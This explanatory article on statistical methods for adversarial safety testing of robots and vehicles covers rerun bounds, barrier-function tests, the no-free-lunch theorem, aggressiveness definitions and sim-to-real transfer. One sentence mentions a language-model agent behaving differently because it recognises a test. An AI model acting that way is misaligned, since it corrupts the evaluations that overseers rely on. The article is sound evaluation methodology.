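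As with training levels, the tester can correct for this by judging the chosen test on a fresh set of runs. If the true failure rate is 10%, the robot has a 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, chance of failing five fresh runs in a row. Even if the tester reruns all 100 apparent failures five times each, the chance that the robot fails at least one of them all five times is only about 0.1%.

Five failures in five fresh runs make a failure rate of 10% very implausible, but they establish with 95% confidence only that the rate is above about 55%. Thirty failures in thirty runs would raise this lower bound to about 90%.

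Another solution is to run every candidate so often that even the most misleading result is fairly accurate. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a formula for this. The paper is about choosing the best or worst of *M* randomly sampled decision rules (here *M* is just a number), but the same mathematics applies to choosing among *M* tests:

runs per candidate = −ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*M*)) / (2ε²), rounded up

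Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance of overstating the chosen test's failure rate by 10 percentage points or more. A single candidate then needs 150 runs, but with 1,000 candidates each needs 494, or 494,000 in total. Screening the candidates quickly and then giving the chosen one 150 fresh runs takes much less work. The paper also notes that its confidence level applies only to the sampled candidates, so an unsampled one may be more extreme.

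Rerunning a test adds no information if the simulator produces the same result every time. The tester can instead move an obstacle by a centimetre or change the friction slightly. If the failure disappears, it depended on exact conditions that may never occur on a real floor. Reruns also cannot correct an error that affects every run, such as one caused by a language-model agent behaving differently because it recognises the test.

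### How strong is the evidence from the barrier experiments?

In the 2020 simulations, the robot crashed in 7 of 20 tests, but Akella and colleagues compared these tests only with recordings of successful runs. It would be better to compare them with runs in which the second robot goes to random positions, with the same speed and minimum distance. Twenty such runs might not have been enough to show that the synthesised tests were harder. If the robot had crashed in one of them, a difference this large in that direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time, or about 6% if it had crashed in two.

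Random positions are also a weak baseline. The second robot could instead drive at the first one, or stay between it and the goal, without using barrier functions. If this caused as many crashes as the minimax tests, the minimax calculation would have added nothing for this system. Akella and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The scores in that study have another weakness. Akella and colleagues measured how hard each run was with the same estimated barrier functions they had used to generate the tests. Here the functions amounted to sensible distances to the goal and the obstacle, so the scores are probably fair. In a more complicated task, an error in the estimated functions could both produce a bad test and make it look hard.

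The test of the four-legged robot is stronger evidence in one respect, because its result is probably not due to lucky selection. Akella and colleagues computed the blocking robots' positions beforehand and do not describe choosing this test from a larger set of trials. Their description suggests that the robot came too close in both runs. Two failures in two runs would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is above about 22%.

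Two runs can't show that the computed positions were harder than others. Two blocking robots and four corners per cell allow only six pairs of positions, so choosing a pair at random in each cell would have been an easy baseline to run. The robot under test reacted slowly, so it might have had the same trouble with almost any obstacle that moved into its path.

The 1,000 random trials in each of the two simulated examples do not fill this gap, because no controller took part in them.

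### Is there a best way to search for failures?

In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) question whether adversarial tests are as efficient as their inventors claim. They adapt a "no free lunch" theorem from optimisation to show that methods that choose from the same set of tests, and never repeat one, are all equally efficient when averaged over all possible systems. This holds even if the methods choose tests in a different order or with different probabilities.

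Suppose, for example, that there are three tests and the tester considers all eight possible patterns of passes and failures equally likely. The system fails the first test in four of the eight patterns, whichever test it is. The result leaves four patterns, and the system fails any remaining test in two of them. The result of one test therefore doesn't help the tester choose the next, so every order takes the same average number of tests to find a failure.

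The assumption that all systems are equally likely is unrealistic, because most real systems behave similarly in similar tests. Weng and colleagues accept that the success of some search methods does not contradict their theorem, because people try those methods on particular kinds of system. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to abandon guided search, though it does cast doubt on any claim that one method is faster on every system.

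### A formal definition of aggressive testing

Weng and colleagues expect a system that is safe against a more aggressive testing method to be safe against a milder one too. They argue that the signs of aggressiveness testers often use, large disturbances and many failures, are unreliable because they don't ensure this.

One definition of how aggressive a method is uses an almost-safe set. This is a set of starting states that contains no failures, and at most a fraction ε of the runs that start in it ever leave it. One method is more aggressive than another if its almost-safe set is a strict subset of the other's. Every starting state that is almost safe against the more aggressive method is then also almost safe against the milder one.

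To check a candidate set, the tester starts runs at random inside it. If enough runs in a row stay inside, the set qualifies. The formula for random tests gives the required number, which is 917 for ε = 1% and a confidence of 99.99%.

In one experiment, Weng and colleagues simulated a car following another vehicle on a straight three-lane road. They gave the lead vehicle five strategies and measured how often two versions of the following car hit it in 1,000 random starts.

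| Strategy of the lead vehicle | Failures, car that can change lanes | Failures, car that stays in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a constant speed | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Brake to a stop | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Cut in, then brake | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Track the predicted path of the car under test | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Strategy learned by a neural network | 40.7% | 41.0% |

The learned strategy is clearly the most aggressive by failure rate, but it missed a collision that the cut-in strategy found. In that scenario, the lead vehicle started in the left lane, 10 metres ahead of the car under test and 15 metres per second faster. Under the cut-in strategy, the lead vehicle waited for the right moment, pulled across and braked, and the car hit it. Under the learned strategy, it pulled across and braked too early, so the car had time to stop.

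For the car that can change lanes, about 7% of all starting states were almost safe against the learned strategy but not against the cut-in one. For about 32%, the reverse was true. So neither strategy is more aggressive than the other under the formal definition. A tester who used only the strategy with the highest failure rate would have missed some of the car's weaknesses.

These sets are estimates with a coarse resolution of 5 metres and 5 metres per second, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. The definition also cannot rank many pairs of methods, and estimating the sets takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. The definition's main advantage is that it records where each method finds failures, which a single failure rate does not show.

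### Why a controller-agnostic score can mislead

Weng and colleagues also tested Cassie, a two-legged robot, in simulation. The robot had to walk forward at 0.4 metres per second while the tester pushed its torso for one second in every two. They tried two controllers that had performed well in earlier work and found that the two were vulnerable to pushes in different directions. A search that starts with the first controller's weak directions would find that controller's failures quickly but the second's more slowly.

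The robot's body and the pushes were the same for both controllers, so a controller-agnostic score gives each push the same difficulty for both. If the pushes rank differently in difficulty for the two controllers, the score is wrong for at least one of them.

Bigger pushes weren't always harder to withstand either. In one condition, the robot was slowing down at a speed of 0.2 metres per second. With the first controller, it withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell at 10. An analysis of what the robot's body can do would probably rate the smaller push as easier.

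Tuning can also make *M* less predictive of a system's results. Engineers may have spent months tuning the controller for narrow gaps and other physically demanding situations, so the remaining faults lie in situations that look easy.

### Measuring how well a score predicts failures

Whether a score predicts failures is a question that a tester can answer by experiment. The procedure for tests with fixed obstacles is simple:

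1. Draw tests at random and compute the score of each before running any.
2. Run the system several times on each test, in random order.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the score's order of difficulty and the order of the failure rates.

The table gives invented results for two robots with the same body but different controllers. A low *M* means the score predicts a hard test.

| Test | *M* (m/s) | Robot A, failures in 20 runs | Robot B, failures in 20 runs |
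|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

For robot A, the two orders agree perfectly, so the correlation is 1. For robot B it is only 0.3, mainly because the robot nearly always fails test 4, which *M* rates as fairly easy. The tester could not have predicted these failures from knowing that *M* works for robot A.

Five tests are far too few in practice. With 100 tests and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.64. Running each test only once would also weaken the correlation, because chance would alter the order of the failure rates.

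A high correlation can be misleading if it comes mostly from easy tests. For example, any sensible score will rate an obstacle in a far corner as easier than one in the robot's path. The tester uses the tests with the lowest *M*, so a more direct check is to compare the system's failure rate on those tests with its failure rate on random ones.

Reactive tests need a different approach, because *M* changes during the run and depends on where the controller steers the robot. The tester can compare whole methods by running the same system against the barrier method, random movements and a simple blocking rule. Neither barrier paper reports such a correlation or comparison.

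### Do simulated failures happen on real machines?

A test that is hard in a simulator may be easy on a real floor, and searching for hard tests in the simulator makes this more likely. Suppose the simulated safety margin is the real margin plus a random simulator error, and that the real margin and the error are independent and vary equally. A test with a simulated margin 40 centimetres below average will typically have a real margin only 20 centimetres below average, because the simulator's error accounts for the other half of the shortfall. By the same selection effect as before, a search for the lowest simulated margin tends to pick tests where the simulator underestimates the real margin.

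One response is to measure the gap between the simulator and the machine, which Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) do in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* with the formula for random tests. They start the machine and a simple model in the same state, give both the same command, and measure the difference between their states after one step. The largest of *N* such differences bounds the difference in at least a fraction 1 − ε of steps, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*. They then add random disturbances up to this size to the model and check the controller in simulation.

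The method was applied to small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot, both modelled as a point that drives forward and turns. The controllers that passed in simulation also reached their goals and avoided obstacles on the real machines, in various random arrangements and without further tuning. This is encouraging evidence that controllers that pass in simulation also pass on real robots, but it doesn't establish how often failures in simulation also occur on real robots.

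The guarantee also applies only to single steps. The model of the four-legged robot updates ten times per second, so a 30-second run has 300 steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the bound, only about 5% of runs will stay within it throughout. The bound assumes that the robot meets the same mix of states and commands as in the sample, but a hard test may push it into unusual ones.

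*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses a similar approach to evaluate how a four-legged robot walks in several environments, using a simulator to reduce the number of runs on the real robot.

Another response is to create the difficulty on the physical test track. *Video2Track* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns videos of real traffic into two-car tests on a proving ground. One car adjusts its path as the car under test reacts, to produce a chosen time gap between their arrivals at the point where their paths cross. The average smallest gap was within half a second of the target for each of four targets. This average was also smaller than with the baseline methods, in both cut-ins and left turns across oncoming traffic.

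Tian and colleagues therefore make the kind of comparison that the barrier experiments lack, using real vehicles. But a small time gap shows that the encounter was close, not that the car under test handled it badly. They also don't take a list of simulated failures and check which ones happen again.

A direct study of transfer would need both simulated failures and simulated passes. Suppose a tester runs 20 of each on the real machine, which fails 12 of the simulated failures and 11 of the simulated passes. The simulator's verdict would then be almost useless for predicting the real result, but a study that reran only the failures could not show this. The tester should run each test several times, with the two groups mixed in random order, and the people who judge the runs should not know which group each test came from.

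An easier first check is to repeat the test in a second simulator with a different physics engine. If the failure occurs in only one simulator, the tester should look for a modelling error before blaming the controller. Agreement between the simulators is weaker evidence, because both may leave out the same thing, such as the delay between a command and the motor's response.
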